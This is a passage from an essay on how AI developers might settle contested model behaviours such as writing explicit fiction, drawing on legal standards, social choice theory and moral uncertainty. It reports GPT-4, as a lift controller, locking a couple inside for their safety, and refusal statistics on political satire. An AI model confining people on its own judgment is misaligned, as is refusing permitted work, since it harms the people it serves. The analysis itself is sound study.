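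Judges can sometimes accept that two reasonable views conflict without choosing between them. In an 1864 case that Rane describes, a buyer and a seller had agreed on cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships had that name and each man meant a different one. The court found both readings reasonable and refused to enforce the contract. A model can't do the same with Ana's request, because refusing it also favors one side.

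### Standards for a role

Courts compare a police officer with a reasonable officer at the scene, so what counts as reasonable already depends on a person's role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. They also argue that developers should stop treating anybody's preferences as the ultimate target.

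One reason, which the surveys also showed, is that a ranking doesn't record why people prefer an answer. We therefore can't tell from it whether two raters who both chose the toned-down story would agree about a better-written explicit one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such judgements in three stages. A person assesses the options separately by each value, such as beauty or dignity, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then chooses.

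Weighing options against each other sometimes fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding 1,000 dollars to one option would make her choose it, but it may not. No scoring system can represent this, because equal scores would mean she is indifferent and unequal scores would mean she prefers one country.

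Defenders of scores reply that other people can exploit someone with gaps in her preferences. Suppose this woman has a ticket to emigrate and 1,000 dollars. She swaps both for a permit to stay, then swaps the permit for a ticket without the money. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she is 1,000 dollars poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on recent work in decision theory, answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, so she would refuse the second swap.

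This matters for adding up preferences because of a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that an AI system and every person it serves satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and share the same beliefs. If the system also prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

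People whose preferences have gaps have no single utility function to put into the sum. The theorem also doesn't fix the weights, so a developer can't use it to decide how much Ana's utility should count compared with Ben's.

The remaining complaint is that expected utility theory covers how people should pursue what they want but not what is acceptable to want. As Gabriel noted, a consistent person can still want to harm others. The theory also gives no guidance on when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems increasingly need to handle such questions.

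Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still treat preferences as evidence of what people value, and they accept that a single score works well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also think developers already train models on standards without describing it that way. A rater who judges whether an answer is harmless is applying a criterion, and may not want that answer for herself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, compare such raters to jurors, who apply the instructions they receive, rather than to voters.

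### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal for general-purpose assistants, which they expect society to revise. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what people want. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects users' values and lets those values change, but doesn't manipulate users. It also respects other people, so if a user is angry enough to hurt someone, it might try to calm them and might refuse to help them do it.

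This is fairly informative about an AI romantic partner. A model that made a lonely user feel guilty for logging off would be manipulating him, even if he gave every message a high rating. It is less informative about Ana's story because, like the word "harmless", it doesn't settle whether Ben's objection counts.

The comparison with human roles also doesn't settle whether an AI assistant should write explicit fiction. A ghostwriter of erotic novels would write it, a school tutor would be dismissed for writing it, and an office assistant could reasonably say she wasn't hired to. A general AI assistant does all three kinds of work, and its role is only a few years old. The companies that sell these assistants have largely defined that role, so a developer that says explicit fiction is not an assistant's job may just be describing its own product.

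Negotiation is important to the proposal because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can agree on standards for a particular kind of system more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. They lean towards standards that not only benefit everybody but that developers could also justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject, as Scanlon requires.

If people still can't agree, a developer could follow the standards they would agree on under hypothetical conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no great loss in letting each group run its own system where it has little effect on outsiders. Continued disagreement is dangerous only when it leads to serious harm to others, and they hope people will then at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Separate services wouldn't satisfy Ben any more than separate settings would, because he would say Ana's service affects him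 too. The proposal needs a reason to discount that effect, and negotiating with Ben may not produce one.

### Appropriateness as a convention

Leibo and colleagues also want many AI systems with different standards, but they understand standards differently. They start from conventions, patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Among strangers, behaviour becomes a norm when people conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. Some norms are written rules, while others, such as how close to stand in conversation, are hard to put into words.

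On this theory, what is appropriate depends on the setting, changes over time and is often arbitrary. Swearing is fine in a comedy-writing app but not in a kindergarten teaching app. Leibo and colleagues think a single standard for every setting would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases nobody, and that today's assistants too often talk like corporate customer service. They would rather let communities adapt models to their own norms. They also distinguish tools from companions, because people expect a friend or partner to remember their history and behave in ways that would be odd in a shop assistant.

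They think societies hold together because courts, legislatures, good manners and the like help people manage conflicts that never go away. They don't expect Ana and Ben to discover a value they secretly share. Any rule for a shared AI system will disappoint some people, and one aim should be to keep those people from feeling shut out. That gives a developer a reason to explain its decision to Ben and let him contest it, even if it decides against him.

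A rule can be a convention without being right, and Leibo and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and cite research that found women are asked to do unrewarding chores at work more often than men. If Ben's community disapproves of explicit fiction, a developer learns what to offer that community, but the disapproval gives Ana no reason to accept the same rule.

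The theory is also harder to apply to a product that Ana and Ben both use, because there is no single community whose norms could be used to decide. There are few precedents for AI romantic partners, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would help create the convention it claimed to follow. If its model spent a few years playing romantic partners, people might come to see this as normal partly because the model had been doing it.

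### How far interpreters agree

A standard is not much use if the people or models applying it reach different verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It let them out later, when it decided that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

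To measure how ambiguous such rules are, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. They then asked five open language models whether chatbot answers in real conversations from the public WildChat collection complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising universal equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

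He and colleagues tried two remedies that lawyers also use. They told the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, and tested this on 5,000 conversations using the five rules that had divided the panel most. Disagreement was at or near its highest without such instructions, although the best instruction varied by rule.

They also had a model reword five rules. In this test, the "reasonable interpreters" were a single model following 12 different methods of interpretation. The measure of disagreement was entropy,

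D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y. On a yes-or-no question, D is 0 if all 12 agree, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. The table gives the average over the same 5,000 conversations.

| Original rule, shortened | Reworded rule, shortened | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
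| Respect privacy and property | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first row suggests one reason for the large improvement. An answer about spreadsheets neither condones nor opposes torture, so some of the original disagreement was probably about whether the rule applied to ordinary conversations at all. The new wording avoids that question by requiring less. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

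All the interpreters were language models, so the results are evidence about how models apply rules in training, not about whether people would agree. Careful drafting might similarly help models agree on what counts as erotica. But Ana and Ben could both accept the same definition and still disagree about whether the model may write erotica.

People may also expect different things of a machine than of a person. In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff gave people moral trade-offs and varied whether a human or an AI had to decide. They found that people's view of the right choice can depend on who decides, and they call such a difference a value fork. If that holds for contested behaviours, a developer can't assume that a model should do whatever a reasonable human would. Someone might accept a novelist writing Ana's story but not an AI writing it, or the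 reverse.

### Starting from the law

Legislatures and courts have already settled many questions about how one person should act for another. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) proposes that developers use these answers to train models. He wants the law to teach models how to behave as well as penalise bad behaviour, which is the role other writers have given it. Statutes and court decisions have public authority and provide a great deal of text for a model to learn from.

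His example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to 1,000 dollars. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, would require the model to stick to what the user authorised and ignore any commission that OpenAI might earn from another hotel. Contract law offers ways to work out what the user probably meant. Criminal law would forbid the model from blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user didn't mind.

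The law is difficult to use as a standard for contested behaviours because they are lawful by definition, and a company may usually decline them too. Boeglin lists the law's incompleteness among the objections he expects. The law on agents gives some guidance, because a loyal agent generally carries out lawful instructions, and this favours Ana if the model is her agent. If it is the company's agent, it should follow the company's policy, but the developer still has to decide what that policy should be.

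### Whether "reasonable" means "popular"

Critics suspect that jurors who say what a reasonable person would do are describing people like themselves. Rane concedes that a century or two ago, people would have considered it unreasonable for a woman to be a lawyer. The problem could be worse for a model used around the world. A system built in the United States to spot poachers near African wildlife parks might flag a farmer who is protecting his livestock. If "reasonable" just means what most people in one place think, the standard relies on a majority opinion that nobody has measured.

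The usual reply is that the reasonable person is not the average person. A jury may find texting at the wheel careless even though many drivers do it. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had such radios, but he reasoned that a whole industry could be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Judges don't always follow the most common usage of a word either. In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided that "carrying" a gun includes having it in a car, although only about a third of the uses in its own newspaper survey went beyond carrying on the person.

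Rane adds that courts let people challenge what counts as reasonable, and that these challenges have changed the standard. For AI, this would mean explaining a model's decisions in terms that ordinary people can understand and dispute.

The reply is convincing about texting and radios because the people being criticised also want to avoid crashes and shipwrecks. Jurors can condemn something they do themselves by appealing to a goal they already have. Ana and Ben share no goal that would settle whether explicit fiction is acceptable. A jury would call the permission reasonable if its members thought like Ana, but not if they thought like Ben. Rawls and Scanlon avoid this dependence on who the jurors are by tying "reasonable" to the reasons people can offer one another, but a developer who adopts their definitions is using their theories rather than the jury's standard.

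The reasonable person standard is more useful for judging how a model does what it is permitted to do. Jurors who disagree about whether adults should have AI romantic partners could still agree that a developer was careless if it knew that some users had stopped seeing their friends and did nothing to warn them.

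## Which preferences should count

Jurors can call a developer careless for ignoring users who stopped seeing their friends, because nearly everyone thinks those users have lost something. But people disagree about whether Ben loses anything when Ana reads a story he will never see. A developer who adds up preferences can't avoid this disagreement by counting Ben's objection like any other preference, because that gives his disapproval some power over what Ana may read. The developer would have to defend that choice, just as it would have to defend ignoring him.

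### Leaving some preferences out

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own life, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he held that people's right to equal consideration requires others to respect their personal preferences but not their external ones, because counting external preferences leads to "double counting".

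Dworkin gives the example of a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but support the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins by 55 to 45, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin objects that the swimmers win partly because other people think well of them.

Leaving out external preferences can also reverse a vote about explicit fiction. Suppose 40 of 100 people want the assistant to write it for them, 25 oppose it because they fear coming across it themselves, and 35 oppose it only because they think nobody should read it. Permission loses 60 to 40 if everyone is counted, but wins 40 to 25 if the 35 are left out.

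Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, compared two defences of permitting pornography. A goal-based defence claims that censorship would do more harm in the long run than pornography does. A rights-based defence holds that censorship is wrong even if pornography leaves the community permanently worse off. Dworkin preferred the rights-based defence because, if enough people hate pornography, a ban might well satisfy more preferences. He imagined people who love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. He argued that counting everyone's preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals, and that it would no longer do so if it gave weight to what Sarah's admirers want. He thought the same problem arises when people want to restrict others because they consider their way of life contemptible.

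John Harsanyi, who defended adding up utilities, excluded a narrower set of preferences, those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help that person hurt another. On this view, Ben's objection counts if he sincerely worries about Ana but not if he enjoys thwarting her. A developer who sees only Ben's vote can't tell which motive he has.

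Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences" in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. Laundering changes which preferences are added up, whereas a right blocks some of the results. Goodin thinks utilitarians can justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences, because people often wish they didn't have some of their wants. He also hopes that people will launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public, since it is embarrassing to argue for a rule out of spite. Someone rating chatbot answers alone at home doesn't feel that pressure.

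### The case for counting them

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody in the pool example counts twice. Each of the 15 admirers has one vote, and ignoring those votes would give them less say than their neighbours. Hart also denied that outvoting people means holding them in contempt, because a majority can think a minority mistaken without thinking it inferior.

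Many external preferences are also worth considering. A rich student may want a college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant because poorer students need it. Cal wants to keep explicit stories away from children. Neither preference is about the person's own life, so a developer who ignored all external preferences to exclude prejudices would also ignore good reasons like these.

A defender of Dworkin can answer that the developer should count the child's own interest once, whether or not any adult cares about it. Otherwise a child with four anxious relatives would matter more than a child with none. This seems right, but children rarely answer surveys, so adults' worries may be the first evidence a developer gets that something is harming children. The developer can treat those worries as a reason to investigate without giving each worried adult extra weight in the total. Ben's objection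 is different if he can't point to anyone who is worse off in a way that Ana would recognise.

Excluding external preferences also removes most of what people think about permissions. A permission concerns what other people may do, so Ana's view that every adult should be free to read explicit fiction is as external as Ben's view that nobody should be. If the developer counts only what people want for themselves, it will nearly always grant permissions, because they benefit the people who would use them and take little from everyone else. If it counts every preference, a large group that disapproves can overrule a small group that strongly wants the permission. The choice of which preferences to count therefore often settles the dispute.

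Some preferences are hard to classify as personal or external. Ben might want to use an assistant that has nothing to do with erotica. This preference is about his own life, but he holds it only because of his view of what others should read. Dworkin gave the example of a white law student who wants white classmates. He doubted that voting could separate such preferences from purely personal ones, and concluded that people need the protection of rights where external preferences are likely to decide the result.

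### One book and two readers

Respecting people's rights can conflict with giving them what they prefer. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather make Prude read it.

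| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society lets people decide what they read themselves, and also follows any preference that everyone shares:

1. Lewd decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
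2. Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He would rather not, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so that is better too.

The result is a cycle. Whichever outcome society picks, one of the others is better by its own rules.

Sen proved that the problem is general. He set three conditions: people may have any coherent rankings, society prefers whatever everyone prefers (the weak Pareto principle), and at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. No method that always identifies a best option meets all three. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't depend on the condition about irrelevant alternatives.

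For the proof, suppose one person decides between w and x, and another between y and z. The first prefers w to x, the second prefers y to z, and everybody prefers x to y and z to w. Then w is better than x and y is better than z because those two people decide, and x is better than y and z is better than w because everyone agrees. Together these rankings form a cycle. If the two pairs share an option, the same reasoning gives a cycle of three, as in the book example. If both people decide between the same two options, their decisions conflict whenever they disagree.

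Disputes about explicit fiction exist because people have such meddlesome preferences, so assuming that they don't is not an easy way out of the paradox. Christian List, in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting the preferences people may have is not an easy way out there either. Republicans want people to be free whatever their neighbours prefer, so their account can't assume that the neighbours are tolerant.

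Prude and Lewd could also make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that letting people give up their rights in this way can restore consistency. It resembles Ana paying for Ben's consent. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage in which the two men do agree that Prude will read, because Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to enjoy the book. Sen's answer, quoted in *Pareto Optimality II* (2017), is that this would be a "peculiarly 'other-regarding' social contract", and that a good liberal reads what he likes and lets others do the same. Enforcing the contract would also require someone to check that Prude was really reading.

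Robert Nozick, an American libertarian, thought that rights shouldn't be part of society's ranking. People first exercise their rights, and society ranks only the options that remain. Under this approach, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. That removes the cycle but violates the Pareto principle, because both men would still have preferred the opposite.

Perhaps the Pareto principle should give way. Farber, an American legal scholar, argues that the principle has no deep connection with autonomy, because it gives people what serves their welfare, which may differ from what they choose for themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended Sen's result to argue that the principle conflicts with every moral value that isn't about welfare, including fairness. They took this as a reason to give up those values, but someone more confident in the values than in the principle can reject the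 principle instead.

Dworkin's distinction explains what went wrong between Prude and Lewd. They agree that Prude should read the book only because each cares about what the other reads. If we look only at what they want for themselves, Prude would rather not read and Lewd would rather read, so both favour Lewd having the book. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung proved the conflict can return even if a theory allows individuals to describe the same events differently, which some people had expected to ease the paradox.

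In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) apply Sen's idea of a protected personal choice to AI. They argue that if someone thinks nudity is intrinsically wrong and wants a phone that blocks it, deciding this by combining many users' views would violate that person's autonomy. By the same argument, Ben's preferences should not decide Ana's settings. Baum and Slavkovik also suggest that a person's role might give them a veto over a shared system, as a doctor might have over a machine that decides which patients to treat first.

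### Three choices in every count

A developer that decides to count every preference still has other decisions to make. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single overall view for an AI system to discover, so the system's designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

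To illustrate standing, he describes a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. The occupants like to arrive early, but everyone else shares the pollution, and one study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. Children are another hard case, and about a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when he wrote. The designers can't leave the question to a vote, because they must first decide who votes. For example, women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

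What people appear to prefer depends on how their preferences are measured. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. He attributes much of the variation to differences in method. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows her views on how people should drive will save energy, and designers could claim that either car follows her true view. If they pick the method that gives the better result, they are making the moral judgement they wanted to leave to her.

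Baum discusses how to combine preferences using the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. People who talked to Tay more had more influence on it, so a vocal minority was able to teach it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have produced a better result, but it would not solve another of Baum's cases. In that case, one person thinks nobody may pollute heavily, another thinks nobody may restrict driving, and neither will accept any trade-off. If both views are treated as infinitely strong, they cannot be added together, but capping their strength misrepresents them both.

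For its 2025 survey, OpenAI chose to recruit people who could read English, to have them rank answers, and which of the resulting proposals to adopt. Each choice is defensible, but someone had to make it before the public's views could affect the Model Spec.

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik conclude that collecting people's views changes who makes a moral judgement but doesn't remove the need for one. They distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision. Their example is whether a moderation system should censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack. Censoring it respects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up exposes her but preserves history and public access. If the system counts the points in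 favour of each option, leaving it up wins by two to one. If a single serious objection is enough to rule out an option, both are ruled out. If the public decides instead, each voter still has to weigh dignity against history.

The best reply is that people can contest a procedure they can see. If a developer discloses that it replaced the 100 annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the 45 who lose from that step can object. They cannot object if an executive privately decides that explicit fiction is acceptable. Baum and Slavkovik accept this point, since they recommend making a procedure's assumptions explicit and keeping it open to challenge and revision.

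Seth Baum also concedes that counting people's views can reduce how far designers impose their own. That is an advantage, especially if the developer fixes its method before seeing the data, so it can't choose a method for the answer it gives. But counting views doesn't in itself make decisions easier to inspect. A developer can publish a rule and its reasons, while a reward model trained on thousands of private ratings may be very hard to examine.

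### Who chooses the standard

Developers who prefer a common standard have to make similar choices. Under public reason, somebody has to decide whether Ben's religious reason can defeat a rule. Scanlon admits only objections about how a principle would affect someone's life, which excludes some of the complaints that Dworkin excludes. Seth Baum points out that a designer who gives an AI system a fixed moral theory must also decide whom to count. He thinks this decision can matter more than whether the designer consults the public, because a utilitarian and a pollster who both ignore future generations will build self-driving cars that behave in much the same way.

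Another choice is whether to consult moral experts or everyone affected. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain why uncertainty leads people to favor democracy. If a developer knew its rule was correct, it could justify the rule by showing that it was correct. Because nobody knows, the developer instead offers the political justification that the people affected had a say.

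But democratic procedures also rest on values, such as the idea that everyone's vote should count equally. Some of the people affected may reject those values, and if nobody can justify the procedure, its results don't justify anything either. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. Voting on the method doesn't solve it. Of the 100 annotators, 55 prefer the explicit story, which wins under majority rule, and the other 45 prefer the toned-down one, which wins under the Borda count. If they all vote for the method that selects the story they prefer, majority rule wins 55 to 45, and the 45 have no more reason to accept this vote than the original one.

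One response defends democracy by its results. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that when voters judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right, larger groups are more likely to reach the right answer. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. Steingrüber and Baum reply that real voters influence one another and may not be competent (if each is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse), and that a group of experts could use the same theorem. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, so people who turned to voting because they doubted this can't easily rely on it.

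Another response is to stop at a value that is less doubtful than the dispute. A developer may be much surer that people deserve an equal say than it is about whether a model should write explicit fiction. Charles Larmore similarly rested his defence of public reason on respect for persons. This response seems better, although it means admitting that the vote rests on a moral commitment.

Steingrüber and Baum also worry that a rule everyone can agree on may be too minimal to regulate much. They suggest that combining expert judgement with public participation may work better in some settings. For explicit fiction, experts could estimate how many children would get past an age check, and the public could decide what number is acceptable.

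### Acting on several moral theories at once

A developer might instead accept that it doesn't know which moral theory is true, and treat this like uncertainty about the weather. A person who isn't sure whether it will rain can still decide to take an umbrella by weighing how likely rain is against how bad it would be to get wet. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend such a rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They call the strength of the reasons that a theory gives for an option its choiceworthiness, and tell people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

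EC(a) = Σ p(T) · CW(a, T).

Here p(T) is the person's confidence in theory T, CW(a, T) is how choiceworthy option a is if T is true, and the sum runs over all the theories the person takes seriously. Baum and Slavkovik give a version that also covers uncertainty about the facts, such as whether an age check works.

Suppose a developer is 70% confident in a permissive view, which holds that adults' freedom matters most, and 30% confident in a restrictive view, which holds that writing erotica is a serious wrong.

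| | Permissive view (70%) | Restrictive view (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit story | 10 | −30 | −2.0 |
| Toned-down story | 4 | −2 | 2.2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explicit story scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the toned-down story scores higher, even though the developer thinks the permissive view is more likely to be true. The rule gives weight to a view the developer thinks is probably false because the stakes are high if that view is right.

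Neither view provides a way to compare its scores with the other's. The restrictive view may imply that an explicit story is 15 times as bad as a toned-down one, but it doesn't imply that the explicit story is three times as bad as it is good on the permissive view. If we divide all the restrictive scores by four, the explicit story's total score rises to 4.75 and the toned-down one's only to 2.65, so the verdict changes. A developer comparing Ana's gains with Ben's losses faces much the same problem. Some theories, including Kant's on many readings, don't give scores, only verdicts about what is permissible.

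For theories that score options but share no common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling each theory's scores so that they all have the same variance, a measure of spread. In the example, this means multiplying the restrictive scores by about 0.3, and the explicit story then wins by about 4.3 to 2.6. But the spread depends on which options are on the list, so adding a fourth answer could change the scale and perhaps the winner. For theories that only rank options, they recommend a form of the Borda count in which each theory's ranking is weighted by the person's confidence in that theory. The Borda count is itself a voting rule, so in this case turning to moral theories would not avoid the need for one.

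A theory can also dominate the sum just because its stakes are enormous. If the developer gave 1% confidence to a view on which the explicit story scores −10,000, that view alone would subtract 100 points. Most people would hesitate to restrict what everyone may read because of a theory they think is almost certainly false, but somebody would have to choose the cut-off for ignoring such theories.

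Steingrüber and Baum treat the rule as a possible rival to democracy, because a developer could use it to justify a decision without asking anyone. They add that the justification is only as strong as the case for the rule. It also depends on the developer's confidence in each theory. Ben could fairly ask why the restrictive view gets 30% and not 60%, and a company whose staff mostly share Ana's outlook would have trouble answering him well. If the company took the figure from a survey, it would have to decide whom to ask and how.

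## Whether a refusal imposes someone else's values

A company that can't defend its figures to Ben might reply that it doesn't need to defend its rule to anyone. If its model refuses to write Ana's story, she is no worse off than before she asked, and she can try another assistant. The company might say that people owe each other a justification only when they force each other to do things, and that a refusal forces nobody. Gabriel and Keeling think that affecting people is enough to require a justification, but their case is much stronger if a refusal can also coerce people.

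### An assistant that won't buy meat

Steingrüber and Baum imagine a personal assistant that won't let its user buy meat because the people who set its rules think buying meat is wrong, though the user disagrees. The assistant limits what he can do, like a self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed, but it doesn't claim authority over him as a teacher does over pupils. If this is coercion, it comes from the people who set the rules. Steingrüber and Baum compare them to an abusive partner who coerces someone indirectly by controlling their bank account.

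Some people argue that the public should choose an AI system's rules because the system would otherwise coerce its users wrongfully. According to Steingrüber and Baum, they have to establish four claims:

1. An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Leaving the rules to experts could not prevent the unjustified coercion.

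The first claim depends on what counts as coercion. Steingrüber and Baum treat it as restricting people's freedom to act as they want. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* defines it more narrowly, so that coercing people usually means threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise be. A ghostwriter who turns down a commission makes no such threat. On either account, it matters what the user could do without the assistant. If shops accept orders only from this assistant, its refusal takes away something the user could once do alone.

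The second claim is false of many refusals. A model that won't write sexual stories about a real person who objects restricts its user, but few people would call that unjustified. For the meat rule, the claim rests on the premises that coercion is wrong unless somebody can justify it, and that nobody is certain enough about the ethics of meat to justify the rule by showing that it is correct. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension between these premises, because people that unsure about ethics may have no right to be sure that coercion is wrong. They suggest that people can be surer about coercion than about meat.

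The third claim faces a regress, because the procedure itself must also be justified. The rules that all users accept may also be too minimal to settle whether the assistant is allowed to buy meat. If the developer fills the gap with a ban, it again imposes a rule that some users never accepted.

The fourth claim looks weakest, because experts could prevent the coercion without a vote by ensuring that people always had several assistants with different rules to choose from.

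### The argument from exit

Steingrüber and Baum argue that the refusal doesn't coerce the user if he can easily use another assistant or buy the meat himself. Neither a supermarket that sells only vegan food nor a bowling club that bans skirts for men and trousers for women coerces people who can go elsewhere. The refusal could become coercive if the assistant became the standard way to shop, whether by law or in practice.

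By this test, Ana has little to complain about. Thubron describes Grok as having looser guardrails than ChatGPT and a "Spicy" mode. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tests how models handle requests for contentious writing, notes that the French company Mistral publishes permissive models small enough for people to run themselves. Ana could also write the story herself. But the AI options may not last. After the scandal over images of undressed people, some regions banned Grok, and its developer, xAI, had to make changes.

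If Ana can easily get her story elsewhere, so can the teenagers Cal worries about. A developer that refuses to write it therefore can't use the argument from exit to say that its rule doesn't burden Ana while also saying that the rule keeps explicit stories away from children. It could still say that the rule makes such stories slightly harder for children to get, or that it doesn't want to write them itself.

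### How few companies there are

Estimates of how concentrated the AI assistant market is vary widely, and they measure different things. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports the analytics firm Similarweb's estimates of visits to chatbot websites. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite, which uses Similarweb's data but also includes mobile apps. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports the prompts that a volunteer panel sent.

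| What was counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits (Similarweb) | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Website and app visits (Graphite) | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Prompts (Comscore) | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 11% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. By that measure, the shares in the first row are about as concentrated as in a market split equally among 2.6 companies, and those in the second row as in one split among 1.5. ChatGPT's share of website visits was even higher in October 2025, at 71.8%.

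A large share doesn't show that people are stuck, because they may like the product. Their behavior when some of them want to leave is better evidence. In early 2026, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon set off a boycott called QuitGPT. According to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026), Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, then slipped to 2.66% in April. ChatGPT still had 76.85%. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. So people can leave, and some already use another app. But the boycott followed a widely reported deal, and users are less likely to hear about a rule that makes a model refuse certain requests.

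### How alike the refusals are

Having several companies to choose from helps users only if the companies' models refuse different requests. Suppose three assistants each refuse 30% of contested requests. If their refusals are unrelated, only 2.7% of contested requests will be refused by all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all follow the same rule, that figure will be 30%, and a user refused by one will gain nothing by trying the other two.

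The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), analyses 13,524 answers to requests about leaders and governments in ten places, five of which actively punish criticism of the authorities. The table shows how often eight of the models refused to write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick.

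| Model | Places that don't punish criticism | Places that do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
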